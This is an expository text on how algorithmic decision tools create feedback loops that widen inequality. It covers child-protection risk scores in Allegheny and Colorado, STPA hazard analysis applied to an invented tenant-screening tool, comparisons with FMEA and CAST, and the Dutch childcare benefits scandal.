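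If offices respond to the tool differently, the resulting gap may appear soon after the tool arrives and then stay level, whereas a loop through retraining should widen the gap after each new version, so timing can help to tell the two causes apart. But staff's responses can also change over time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. As senior staff leave, the tool may gain influence even if nobody changes it. The study found no evidence that this pattern differed by the child's race.

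Running a frozen model alongside a retrained one can isolate the effect of retraining, but only if each model makes decisions in its own offices. If an agency uses the retrained model everywhere and just calculates what the frozen one would have recommended, the frozen model's inputs will include records that the retrained model's decisions helped to create. The comparison then misses part of the loop.

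A frozen model also goes out of date. If group B's circumstances have changed, some of the difference between the two models will come from the retrained one learning about that change. A third model, retrained only on randomly chosen cases, would separate this effect from the loop's. In the benefits example, the gap is 12 points with ordinary retraining and 8 with the frozen tool. If the third model produced a gap of 9 points, 1 of the extra 4 points would come from keeping up with outside change and 3 from the loop. Collecting enough random cases to train the third model could be expensive.

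When an agency cannot experiment, researchers can fit a simulation to its records. They set the strength of each link in the loop so that the simulation matches the records, then remove the link from decisions to later data and run the simulation again. The difference in inequality between the two runs estimates how much the loop widens it.

Several models of a loop may fit the same historical data. A strong loop with no outside trend could widen a gap from 5 points to 12, and so could a weak loop with a strong trend. Researchers can leave the last few years of data out of the fitting and see which model predicts them better, but both may do well. It is safer to measure the most important link separately, for example through randomly chosen cases, and fit only the rest of the model to the historical data.

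People may also respond to a change in ways that don't appear in past records. In 2012, Instagram restricted harmful searches to protect users, but promoters of self-harm and eating disorders adapted and became more popular (Matias and Wright, 2022, *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*). Matias and Wright conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict or assess this kind of feedback. Researchers can test any one version of an adaptive algorithm for bias, although the result may not apply to the next version, so the paper goes too far in arguing that such algorithms cannot be tested for bias at all.

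### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County introduced its tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect in August 2016. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on sources such as court and jail records and the family's past contact with child protection. Race is not an input. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override this. About 13.5% of the county's population is Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child.

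On paper, the tool could be part of a reinforcing loop:

score → (+) investigations → (+) contact with child protection on record → (+) score at the next report

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. These are the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
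|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have more than doubled the gap, but staff using it produced a slightly smaller gap than before. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 staff and found that they considered each report as a whole and allowed for the tool's limitations.

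The hypothetical policy would also have investigated about 59% of these children, compared with 47% under the staff's decisions, which may account for part of its larger gap. But if the county had investigated only the children in the top category, where investigation was the default, it would have investigated far fewer children and still reached 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Staff therefore seem to have reduced the tool's disparity, although the county never let the tool decide alone.

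Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap was 9.2 points, and the tool reduced it by 6.0 points. The tool also appeared to reduce the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

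The findings of these studies are compatible, although they seem to support opposite policies on staff discretion. Staff and tool together can do better than either alone, and the studies use different comparisons. The first mainly compares staff using the tool with the tool alone. Staff limited the tool's disparities, which suggests giving them plenty of discretion. The second compares staff using the tool with staff before they had it. Differences in racial gaps between individual screeners shrank after the tool was introduced, and most of the improvement came from reports that it sent for investigation by default, which suggests limiting discretion.

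The size of the improvement is less certain. The gap fell by 0.7 points in Stapleton and colleagues' figures and by 3.3 in the later study. The first figure is based on counts of children between 2015 and 2018, and the second on counts of reports over almost ten years, so they are not directly comparable.

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the racial gap in cases opened for services shrank, partly because more white children had cases opened. Opening more cases benefits those children only if the services help them. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both Black and white families. The rate of dismissed reports followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. The rate of investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by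 18% for both. These measures rely on the judgement of the agency and the courts, so they are not independent evidence of maltreatment.

None of the Allegheny studies observed a closed loop. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the first independent evaluation, examined accuracy, workload, racial disparities and consistency, but with only 17 months of follow-up. Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than three years. In their yearly figures, the investigation gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then rebounded, although it stayed lower for high-risk reports. A feedback loop could cause a rebound, but so could staff turnover, changes in the families reported, or the county's replacement of the model in November 2018 and update in January 2019. The study was not designed to separate these causes.

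### Two trials in Colorado

Grimon and Mills's trial provides stronger evidence of what this kind of tool does because it randomized which families had their scores shown. It covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Staff investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, but children whose scores were visible had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Hospital records are a better measure of harm here than child-protection records because they do not depend on whether staff chose to investigate.

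Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large when staff could see the score. These reductions were not statistically significant, and only about 4% of the children were Black. The evidence was clearer that staff became less likely to investigate Black children with low scores, whom they had previously investigated more often than other low-scoring children.

The trial compared having the tool with not having it. It did not test retraining the model, which was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014, years before the trial began. A lasting loop was still possible because most of the model's predictive power came from families' earlier contact with child protection, but Grimon and Mills did not examine whether the investigations in their trial raised families' later scores.

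In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of staff discussions from the other trial, in Douglas County. The transcripts covered 207 reports, some of which went to teams that could see the risk score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often said that the tool relied too much on a family's history. They changed a decision because of a high score only twice.

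If scores rarely change decisions, a loop that depends on those decisions must be weak. But the transcripts come from soon after the tool was introduced, and staff may come to rely on it more. A score can also affect a decision without anyone mentioning it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score seems to have prompted staff to discuss how a family's situation had changed, and they made better choices without simply following the score.

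All these field studies concern child protection in two American states, so they are a poor guide to lending or hiring. Eiermann notes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that research on how risk scores affect officials' decisions overwhelmingly covers single jurisdictions in criminal justice, and that whether the results apply elsewhere is largely uncertain.

Researchers could use Allegheny's records to test for a loop without a new experiment. A score of 18 usually triggers an investigation by default, while a score of 17 does not, even though families with these scores are very similar. Rittenhouse and colleagues are already studying how investigations affect children near this threshold. Researchers could also look at the scores these families receive the next time someone reports them.

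Suppose staff investigate 70% of families who score 18 and 50% of those who score 17, and at the next report the first group scores 0.4 points higher than the small initial difference would predict. Since the default led to 20 extra investigations per 100 families, each one would have raised the next score by about 2 points (0.4/0.2). This estimate would cover only families who were reported again, and an investigation may affect whether a family is reported again. But if the increase was larger for Black families, or if the default led to more extra investigations of them, that would be direct evidence that the loop was widening the gap.

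## Hazard analysis of a decision tool, step by step

Analysts have to suspect that a feedback loop exists before they can measure it, and they can use STPA to look for loops before a tool has made any decisions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, map the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

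This example uses an invented tenant-screening tool, which a developer sells to an online platform where landlords advertise homes. Each applicant's score is the tool's prediction, in per cent, of their chance of paying a year's rent on time. The platform wants to recommend everyone whose real chance is at least 80%, so it labels applicants who score 80 or more "recommended" and the rest "not recommended". Landlords make the final decision, but they rarely choose anyone the platform does not recommend. The score depends on income, past rent payments and the number of addresses in the past two years. Once a year, the developer retrains the tool on rent payments from tenancies arranged through the platform.

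### Step 1: Losses, hazards and safety constraints

Analysts first ask what each group of stakeholders values, then restate each value as a loss. Applicants want a secure home, landlords want their rent, and a tenants' association does not want housing to become more unequal. This gives three losses:

- L-1: People lose, or cannot get, a secure home.
- L-2: The gap between groups in access to secure housing widens.
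- L-3: Landlords lose rent.

The method works for any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check whether AI systems meet ethical requirements, lists "loss of fairness" as one example, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) counts discriminatory service as a loss. A loss should not name a cause, such as "model error", because that would narrow the search too early.

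A hazard has to be something the system's designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can control whether it releases radioactive material but not the wind. The platform likewise cannot control a housing shortage, which is the kind of worst-case condition in which turning someone away could leave them homeless.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
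|---|---|---|
| H-1: The system turns away applicants who meet the 80% standard. | L-1 | SC-1: The system must not turn away applicants who meet the standard. |
| H-2: The system turns away such applicants more often in one group than in another. | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: The system must not turn away such applicants more often in one group than in another. |
| H-3: The system places tenants in homes whose rent they cannot pay. | L-1, L-3 | SC-3: The system must not place tenants in homes whose rent they cannot pay. |

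Each constraint requires that the corresponding hazard not occur. No real tool could satisfy all three perfectly, and SC-1 and SC-3 conflict, because a lower cut-off turns away fewer good tenants but lets in more people who will fall behind. Stakeholders therefore have to agree on how many errors of each kind they will tolerate. Analysts can also add constraints for when a hazard has already occurred. For example, if the system turns away someone who meets the standard, the platform must detect the mistake and reopen the application.

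### Step 2: The control structure

The next step is to map who controls whom. The table lists the controllers from highest authority to lowest. Applicants are at the bottom of the structure because everyone else's decisions affect them and they have no authority over anyone.

| Controller | Control actions, running down | Feedback signals, running up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets rules for the developer and the platform, orders audits | Audit reports, complaints |
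| Developer | Trains and updates the model | Rent payments from the platform's tenancies |
| Platform, using the tool | Scores and labels applicants | Applications, landlords' choices, rent payments |
| Landlord | Accepts or refuses applicants | Documents from applicants, rent payments from tenants |

The platform is above the landlord here because its labels usually determine the landlord's decision, although this placement is not obvious, since the landlord can ignore them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, discuss a similar question about a hospital tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The tool controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings; otherwise it only informs them. Leveson and Thomas note that putting an arrow in the wrong category rarely changes the results much, because analysts examine faulty instructions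 in step 3 and faulty information in step 4.

Analysts can use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so it needs the wheels' speed to detect skidding. The tool's developer is responsible for keeping scores accurate in every group, so it needs rent records from some low-scoring applicants to learn how often such applicants would pay. Because landlords rarely accept them, the developer gets hardly any of these records.

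Drawing the structure can also reveal feedback that reaches someone who cannot use it. For example, refused applicants might complain about a wrong score to the landlord, who has no way to correct it.

### Step 3: Unsafe control actions

Analysts then take each control action and ask how it could create a hazard. There are four standard types.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
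| Not given | UCA-1: The platform does not recommend an applicant who meets the standard. | H-1, H-2 |
| Given | UCA-2: The platform recommends an applicant for a home whose rent they cannot pay. | H-3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: The platform corrects an applicant's score after the landlord has let the home to someone else. | H-1 |
| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | UCA-4: The platform keeps the "not recommended" label on an applicant who has since come to meet the standard. | H-1, H-2 |

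Each entry names the controller, the action, what is wrong with the action and the circumstances that make it hazardous. It must describe the circumstances as they are, not as the controller believes them to be. For example, an entry can say "an applicant who meets the standard" but not "an applicant whom the model underrates", because the second phrase includes a cause, which belongs in step 4.

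The second of the four types includes giving too much or too little of something, or acting in the wrong direction, such as asking a low-risk tenant for a larger deposit than a high-risk one. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that does not ensure that analysts think of every situation in which an action could be hazardous. If nobody on the team knows how people live after a refusal, the team may miss what happens when those people apply again.

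Analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. Landlords can overrule the "not recommended" label, but UCA-1 stays on the list because in the worst case they follow it.

### Step 4: Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. For UCA-1, the platform's server might crash, the software might round a score of 80.4 down to 80 and then require more than 80, or the developer might send the platform the wrong cut-off. Analysts also consider good decisions that are not carried out. For example, the platform might recommend an applicant, but the landlord might refuse them because of a foreign-sounding name.

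Feedback loops usually involve the process model. The handbook's aircraft example has a similar problem. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero even though the aircraft is still moving, so the brake computer registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. The braking system has distorted the signal it relies on, and the tenant-screening tool can do the same in two ways.

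In the first scenario, the model gives people who have recently arrived in the country a typical score of 72 because they have no local rent history, although 85% of them would pay. The platform does not recommend them, landlords choose other people, and the newcomers never produce a rent record on the platform. When the developer retrains the model, the new data contains no evidence that the score of 72 is too low. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, this is a model loop.

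In the second scenario, an applicant scores 78 and cannot get a long lease. Over the next year, they live in three short lets. The tool takes off 4 points for each extra address, so their score falls to 66, although their income and payment habits have not changed. Another applicant, who scored 82 and got a home, still has 82 a year later. The gap between the two has grown from 4 points to 16.

This second loop is a feature loop, so it works even if the developer never retrains the model. If short lets cost more and use up someone's savings, they also create an individual loop.

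In both scenarios, the process model is wrong because the tool's own decisions have distorted the signals that feed it.

| | Missing rent records | Short lets |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Rent payments | Address history |
| How refusals distort the signal | Refused applicants produce no rent record | Refused applicants move more often |
| Error in the process model | The model keeps underrating newcomers | The score counts forced moves as a sign of unreliability |
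| Type of flaw in the handbook | The controller does not get feedback it needs | The controller gets correct feedback but misinterprets it |

The loops can also strengthen each other. Each short let pushes a person further below the cut-off, so they are less likely ever to produce the rent record that could correct the model.

Analysts then turn each scenario into a requirement that someone can check:

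- R-1: For each group, the developer must know to within 5 percentage points how often applicants who score below 80 would pay.
- R-2: A refusal must not lower an applicant's later score through the moves that follow it.

The platform could check R-1 by recommending a random sample of low-scoring applicants and covering any losses to their landlords. If about 85% of them paid, the developer would need records from roughly 200 tenancies in each group to reach the required precision. The platform could check R-2 by calculating every returning applicant's score twice, once with all their addresses and once without those added since the refusal. In the example, the results would be 66 and 78, so the tool would fail this check.

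Neither requirement specifies a design. The developer could meet R-2 by dropping addresses from the score, by limiting how many points an applicant can lose for them, or by ignoring recent moves for people the platform has refused. Leveson and Thomas advise against fixing a solution too early because this can hide better ones. They also recommend recording the purpose of each result. R-2 prevents the short-let scenario, which leads to UCA-1, then H-2, then L-2. A manager who wants to drop R-2 to save money can therefore see that this could widen the gap in access to housing.

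Step 4 depends most on the analysts' imagination. A common mistake is to list single factors, such as "missing data", without explaining how they arise. That entry would be true of the tenant-screening tool, but it would not show that the tool's refusals cause the data to be missing. Thomas's tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

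### Starting from failures

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from the ways in which a part or a step can fail. Analysts list everything the system has to do, then ask how each function could go wrong. For each failure, they score three things from 1 to 10: how severe the effect would be, how likely the cause is, and how hard the failure would be to detect. They multiply these to get a Risk Priority Number:

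priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose the tenant-screening tool sometimes confuses two people with the same name when it matches applicants with their past rent payments. An analyst might score this failure 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 6 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get 144. The developer would fix the failures with the highest numbers first. This ranking can be misleading, because a severe failure that is fairly rare and easy to notice (9 × 4 × 4) gets the same number as a minor one that is common and hard to notice (2 × 8 × 9).

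An analyst using FMEA could easily miss the short-let loop, because the tool correctly performs its function of counting an applicant's addresses. The analyst might still list "penalises people for moves that a refusal caused" as an unintended effect, but nothing in the method would prompt them to connect the refusal with the later score. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts who examine parts separately assume that the parts are not subject to feedback loops.

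According to a presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, FMEA also covers failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, while STPA also covers systems that are reliable but unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison so far, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They also report that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These cases are the most convincing evidence, because the cause of an accident does not depend on anyone's opinion of the method. But Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and their handbook gives no details of the comparisons, though it refers readers to workshop presentations for some of them.

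In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) directly compared both methods on AI software that turns written descriptions into pictures. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unsuitable content, and using the finished product to plan a film. The same researcher led all the analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

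| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe control actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are the same, but the lists were not meant to be exhaustive, and a failure is not quite the same as an unsafe control action. Both methods found a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the software would serve artists from those groups badly.

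The methods differed more in the kinds of problems they revealed. With STPA, the researchers also found faults in how teams worked together. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team also got no feedback from the filter that checked finished pictures, so it could not use its results to adjust the model. This missing feedback is the same type of flaw as the missing rent records in the tenant-screening example.

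The study therefore suggests that STPA finds different problems, but does not show that it finds more. Because one person led both analyses, ideas from one could have carried over to the other. The study also had no independent list of real harms to test the results against, and Rismani and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. A better test would give separate teams the same tool, with a known feedback loop, and count how many teams found the loop with each method.

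### Starting from an accident

CAST applies the same accident model after a loss. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists it as one of four widely used systems methods for analysing accidents. Investigators establish what happened and reconstruct the control structure as it was at the time. To examine each controller's part in the loss, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its decisions made sense to the people involved. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or pressure to cut costs, and recommend changes.

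Suppose the platform refuses a tenant five times in two years, and they become homeless. Investigators might find that the landlords trusted the label, the platform trusted the score, and the developer had no data on refused applicants. Each acted reasonably on the information available. If the investigation stopped at the last landlord's decision, the feedback loop would remain in place.

CAST investigators study one scenario that they know occurred, while STPA analysts consider many without knowing which will happen. The results of either method can improve the other. For example, if investigators discover the short-let loop, the developer can add it to the STPA scenarios for its next product.

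CAST is hard to apply to a slowly widening gap because there may be no event that prompts an investigation. If the refusal rate for one group rises by half a percentage point a year, no single refusal stands out. Someone has to notice the trend and decide that it counts as a loss.

### Adapting hazard analysis to AI

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers on STPA and machine learning, most of them about vehicles, ships or robots. Only two covered the development of a system as well as its operation. This is a serious gap for analysing feedback loops, because the missing rent records cause harm when the developer retrains the model. Qi and colleagues propose extending STPA's control structure to include data collection and training.

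Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's adaptation, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), covers decisions about people more directly. They intend it for people with no training in system safety. They developed it by applying STPA to three systems: the sepsis warning tool, software that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin, and the image generator.

PHASE keeps the four steps and adds guidance on how to apply them. Its losses include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or diversity, as well as injury and poor performance, and it refers analysts to existing lists of such harms. It also gives examples of where to draw a system's boundary, since developers control different things when they collect data, train a model and deploy it. Its guidance on unsafe control actions covers bad design decisions and poor communication as well as malfunctions.

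Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

1. Analysts can find hazards that arise from the whole system, including small problems that build up across several teams.
2. They can take account of social causes and social harms.
3. They can trace each harm to the people who are able to prevent it.
4. They can keep track of new hazards as the model, its users and the organisation change.

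The tenant-screening example illustrates the first three benefits. The short-let loop involves the platform, landlords and the housing market, its effect is social, and R-2 makes the developer responsible for preventing it. The fourth benefit matters most for a tool that the developer retrains every year, but it is still a prediction because none of the three case studies followed a system through successive versions.

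There is little evidence that people using PHASE find more hazards than they would with other methods. Four graduate students tried a draft, and their comments made the wording clearer, but the study did not compare PHASE with another method. Its image-generation case uses the same six losses as the 2023 study, so it is not an independent test.

Like STPA, the method is also limited by describing relationships as control and feedback. This fits a landlord accepting a tenant better than it fits neighbouring landlords influencing one another's views of newcomers. Rismani and colleagues warn that organisations could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

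In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues base Fairness Hazard Analysis on Preliminary Hazard Analysis, an older method for listing hazards early in a project and rating their severity and likelihood. Analysts draw the steps of a decision process, then check each person or program in it against eight sources of unfairness, such as unrepresentative training data or stereotypes. They rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, change the process to reduce the risk, and repeat the analysis.

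Three of the researchers tried this on an invented hiring process. One program extracts information from CVs, another ranks the candidates, a recruiter chooses whom to interview, and a final step records the decisions. The researchers identified eight hazards. For example, the first program might treat a career break for maternity leave as a lack of experience, and the recruiter might trust the ranking too much. They proposed adding a second recruiter who reviews the same shortlist independently and discusses any disagreements with the first.

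The analysts gave no risk rating to one of the eight hazards, the ranking's preference for candidates from prestigious universities, which they treated as intentional. Candidates from other universities might object. In STPA, they would count as stakeholders, so the analysts would at least have to decide whether the preference causes an unacceptable loss.

The hiring example also shows how analysts can miss a feedback loop. For every hazard, they traced unfairness only forwards, from the CV to the final record. They recognised that a model trained on past hires could favour men, but they did not trace the recruiter's choices back into the data for the next ranking model.

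Broccia and colleagues presented the method to two focus groups of six academics each. The participants found it clear and liked that it covers the whole process, but they only saw a presentation and a video and did not carry out an analysis. One participant suggested simulating feedback loops to check whether a fix still works in the long term. Another said that ratings of impact and likelihood are subjective. As with PHASE, the evaluation did not compare the method with another, so there is no evidence yet that Fairness Hazard Analysis finds more.

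### Finding a loop without knowing its size

An analyst can use STPA to show that a loop is possible, but not how strong it is or how likely it is to matter. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure is not a simulation. In the tenant-screening example, the short-let loop might cause 5 wrongful refusals a year or 5,000, and the analysis would look the same. A developer with dozens of scenarios and a limited budget needs that information to decide which to address first.

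Leveson and Thomas deliberately avoid probabilities. Software does not break down at random as a worn part does, so there is no natural failure rate to estimate. People are also poor at judging how likely unusual events are, and Leveson and Thomas have seen project teams wrongly dismiss plausible causes of accidents as extremely unlikely.

These arguments are stronger for aircraft than for decision tools. Mid-air collisions are so rare that engineers may never have enough data to estimate their probability. A tenant-screening platform makes thousands of similar decisions a year, so its operator can reasonably measure many of their effects after launch, even if guessing a probability beforehand may be unwise.

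STPA helps with this by identifying what to measure. Every safe design relies on assumptions, and Leveson and Thomas recommend choosing warning signs that show when an assumption is no longer true. Their example is a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its designers assumed that, over the following 20 years, there would be no more than 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. Aviation authorities can monitor how crowded the sky is and review the system before traffic exceeds that limit. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the warning signs.

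The two loops in the tenant-screening example involve assumptions of the same kind. The developer assumes that applicants who score below 80 have less than an 80% chance of paying, and that a refusal does not affect an applicant's later score. R-1 and R-2 test these assumptions, and the results can show how much a loop matters.

Suppose 500 refused applicants, 250 from group A and 250 from group B, apply again within a year. The platform calculates their scores with and without the addresses added since the refusal. In group A, 15 people fail only because of those addresses, and in group B, 45 do. The loop has therefore raised the refusal rate by 6 percentage points in group A and 18 in group B, which widens the gap by 12 points. This estimate is too high if some people would have moved anyway. It also leaves out anyone who gave up applying, so it could miss part of the harm.

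Before launch, the developer has to choose which scenarios to deal with first without any returning applicants to count. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to, but here both loops lead to the same losses, so the developer has to rely on judgement. After launch, the platform can check R-2 as soon as refused applicants start to return. R-1 takes longer to check because the developer has to wait a year to learn whether the sampled tenants paid their rent.

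## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a system failure

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From the late 2000s, and especially after about 2014, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. It ordered them to repay their benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), a master's thesis on the case, lists bankruptcies, divorces and mental health problems among the consequences. In the worst cases, parents lost custody of their children because the debts had pushed them below the minimum standard of living.

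Benefit fraud became a major political issue in April 2013, when it emerged that a group of Bulgarians had used false Dutch addresses to claim rent and health benefits on a large scale. Parliament demanded a tougher approach. The government at first defended the authority's actions, but press investigations and parliamentary inquiries revealed more and more mistakes, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. It promised compensation, including a standard payment of €30,000, to people the authority had wrongly accused. The standard payments alone would total about €780 million for the 26,000 families in Dobbe's 2022 figure.

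### A model, a database and a list

Three systems affected whom the authority checked, and evidence about one of them does not necessarily apply to the others.

The first was a risk-scoring model that selected applications for manual review. The benefits division hired a manager from the consultancy Deloitte from 2013 to 2016 to develop the model further, and an inquiry committee of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, questioned the manager. If the model selected a change to an existing benefit, the authority kept paying the old amount until staff finished their review, according to a report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate.

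The second was a database called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility). Staff used it to record "signals", such as tips from the public or suspicions from colleagues, but it did not calculate anything.

The third was a monitoring list. The authority normally processed applications and changes automatically, but for anyone on this list, staff had to check each one by hand and ask for evidence.

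The best source on FSV and the list is *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), which the tax authority commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC. PwC studied the 9,084 people the benefits division had registered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. It read 450 files, piecing each one together from about ten computer systems, and scaled up the results. It did not judge whether the suspicions were justified.

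| | Risk-scoring model | FSV | Monitoring list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Selected applications for manual review | Stored signals of possible fraud and other notes | Sent everything a listed person submitted to manual review |
| How a case got there | A calculated score | Staff thought a signal worth investigating | Staff could add someone after registering them in FSV |
| Scale, 2014–2019 | Over 90,000 applications | 9,084 people | 4,343 of those 9,084 people |

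The figure for the model comes from a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer. Only 28% of those applications, or about 25,000, were for childcare benefit, and the rest were for rent benefit. The table also leaves out people whom other parts of the tax authority registered in FSV. In total, about 270,000 individuals and small business owners were on the authority's fraud lists, according to the trade publication Nextens. A separate policy compensates them only if the registration actually affected them, according to another letter published by the Tweede Kamer.

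### The hazard analysis

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) presents an STPA of the scandal based on the thesis. Enbergs chose STPA over CAST, which is designed for analysing harm that has already happened, to show officials a method they could use on systems they were still designing or running, and to derive safety requirements for other welfare systems, including a set of warning indicators.

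Enbergs picked the case partly because its outcome was already known, so the analysis cannot show that a team using STPA in 2013 would have found the same problems or recognised which mattered most.

The thesis identifies four losses: mistreatment of citizens and organisations, administrative exclusion, system loss and waste of resources. Administrative exclusion means someone is wrongly classified and cannot get the error corrected, which Enbergs calls a "digital cage". System loss means the system no longer serves its purpose. The thesis does not list a widening gap between groups as a loss, although further down it names bias in the model as a possible source of misclassification.

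The thesis then lists six hazards. PwC did not use STPA, but its findings include an example related to each one.

| Hazard | Losses | Related finding from PwC |
|---|---|---|
| The process and the model misclassify citizens. | Mistreatment | Staff stopped the benefits of about 500 people without having established that anything was wrong. |
| Citizens have no support process. | Mistreatment, exclusion | About 500 of the 2,300 people who sent in evidence never got a reply. |
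| Standards for sharing data with other organisations are low. | Mistreatment, exclusion | Staff shared information on about 100 people with bodies such as the police and municipalities. |
| There is no procedure for recovering from failures. | Mistreatment, system loss, waste | Staff deleted the signals of only 21 of the 9,084 people. |
| The authority does too little to correct and improve the system. | System loss, waste | Staff stopped about 250 people's benefits on the day of registration without investigating. About half of these cases came after 2016, although the policy announced that year was against it. |
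| Operators do not know whether the system is in a safe state. | Mistreatment, exclusion, system loss | FSV kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported an entry. |

Several of these are not hazards in the strict sense, because they describe missing controls rather than dangerous states. The lack of a support process, for example, could help cause a hazard such as "the authority demands money from people who do not owe it". Enbergs also derived the hazards from the unsafe control actions, whereas the *STPA Handbook* starts with the hazards. When the disaster is already known, deriving hazards this way makes it easy to list everything that was wrong with the organisation without identifying which faults caused the harm.

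Enbergs used a large language model to search the many official documents on the case. A program split the documents into short passages and found the 20 that best matched each question, and the model summarised them. This makes a huge archive manageable, but a summary of fragments can lose distinctions, such as the one between FSV and the monitoring list, so its claims need checking against the original documents.

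### Three mechanisms

The 2025 paper groups the problems into three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other industries.

The first is poor coordination between controllers. Several divisions of the tax authority recorded signals in FSV, but they followed different rules. PwC found that the benefits division assessed a signal first and registered it only if it seemed worth investigating. The divisions for individuals and small businesses registered signals immediately and assessed them afterwards. If they dismissed a signal, they marked it "closed", but other staff could still see it. An entry could therefore be a suspicion that had already been assessed or one that nobody had examined yet. In the early years, about 4,500 employees could read these entries.

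Benefits staff also used FSV for matters unrelated to suspected fraud, such as a question about how long a decision would take. About a fifth of the people in PwC's study were in FSV because of a request of broadly this kind. Some had reported being victims of identity fraud.

The second mechanism is a runaway feedback loop. According to Enbergs and colleagues, people on the monitoring list faced more scrutiny and so were more likely to be judged fraudulent, rightly or wrongly. They add that the authority used data from the list to train and test its risk models until 2019. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. A family that reported three changes a year, such as new working hours or a different nursery, would have had about 14 manual reviews in that time.

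The third is a mismatch between the process models of different staff. FSV had a tick box labelled "1x1", which meant that a case needed individual attention because of possible fraud. The authority's debt collectors thought it meant proven fraud, so they could refuse a personal payment plan, which would have limited repayments to what the person could afford. PwC found that 4,108 people had the mark, and about 1,000 of them were refused a payment plan or debt settlement. PwC could not establish how many of these refusals were due to the mark.

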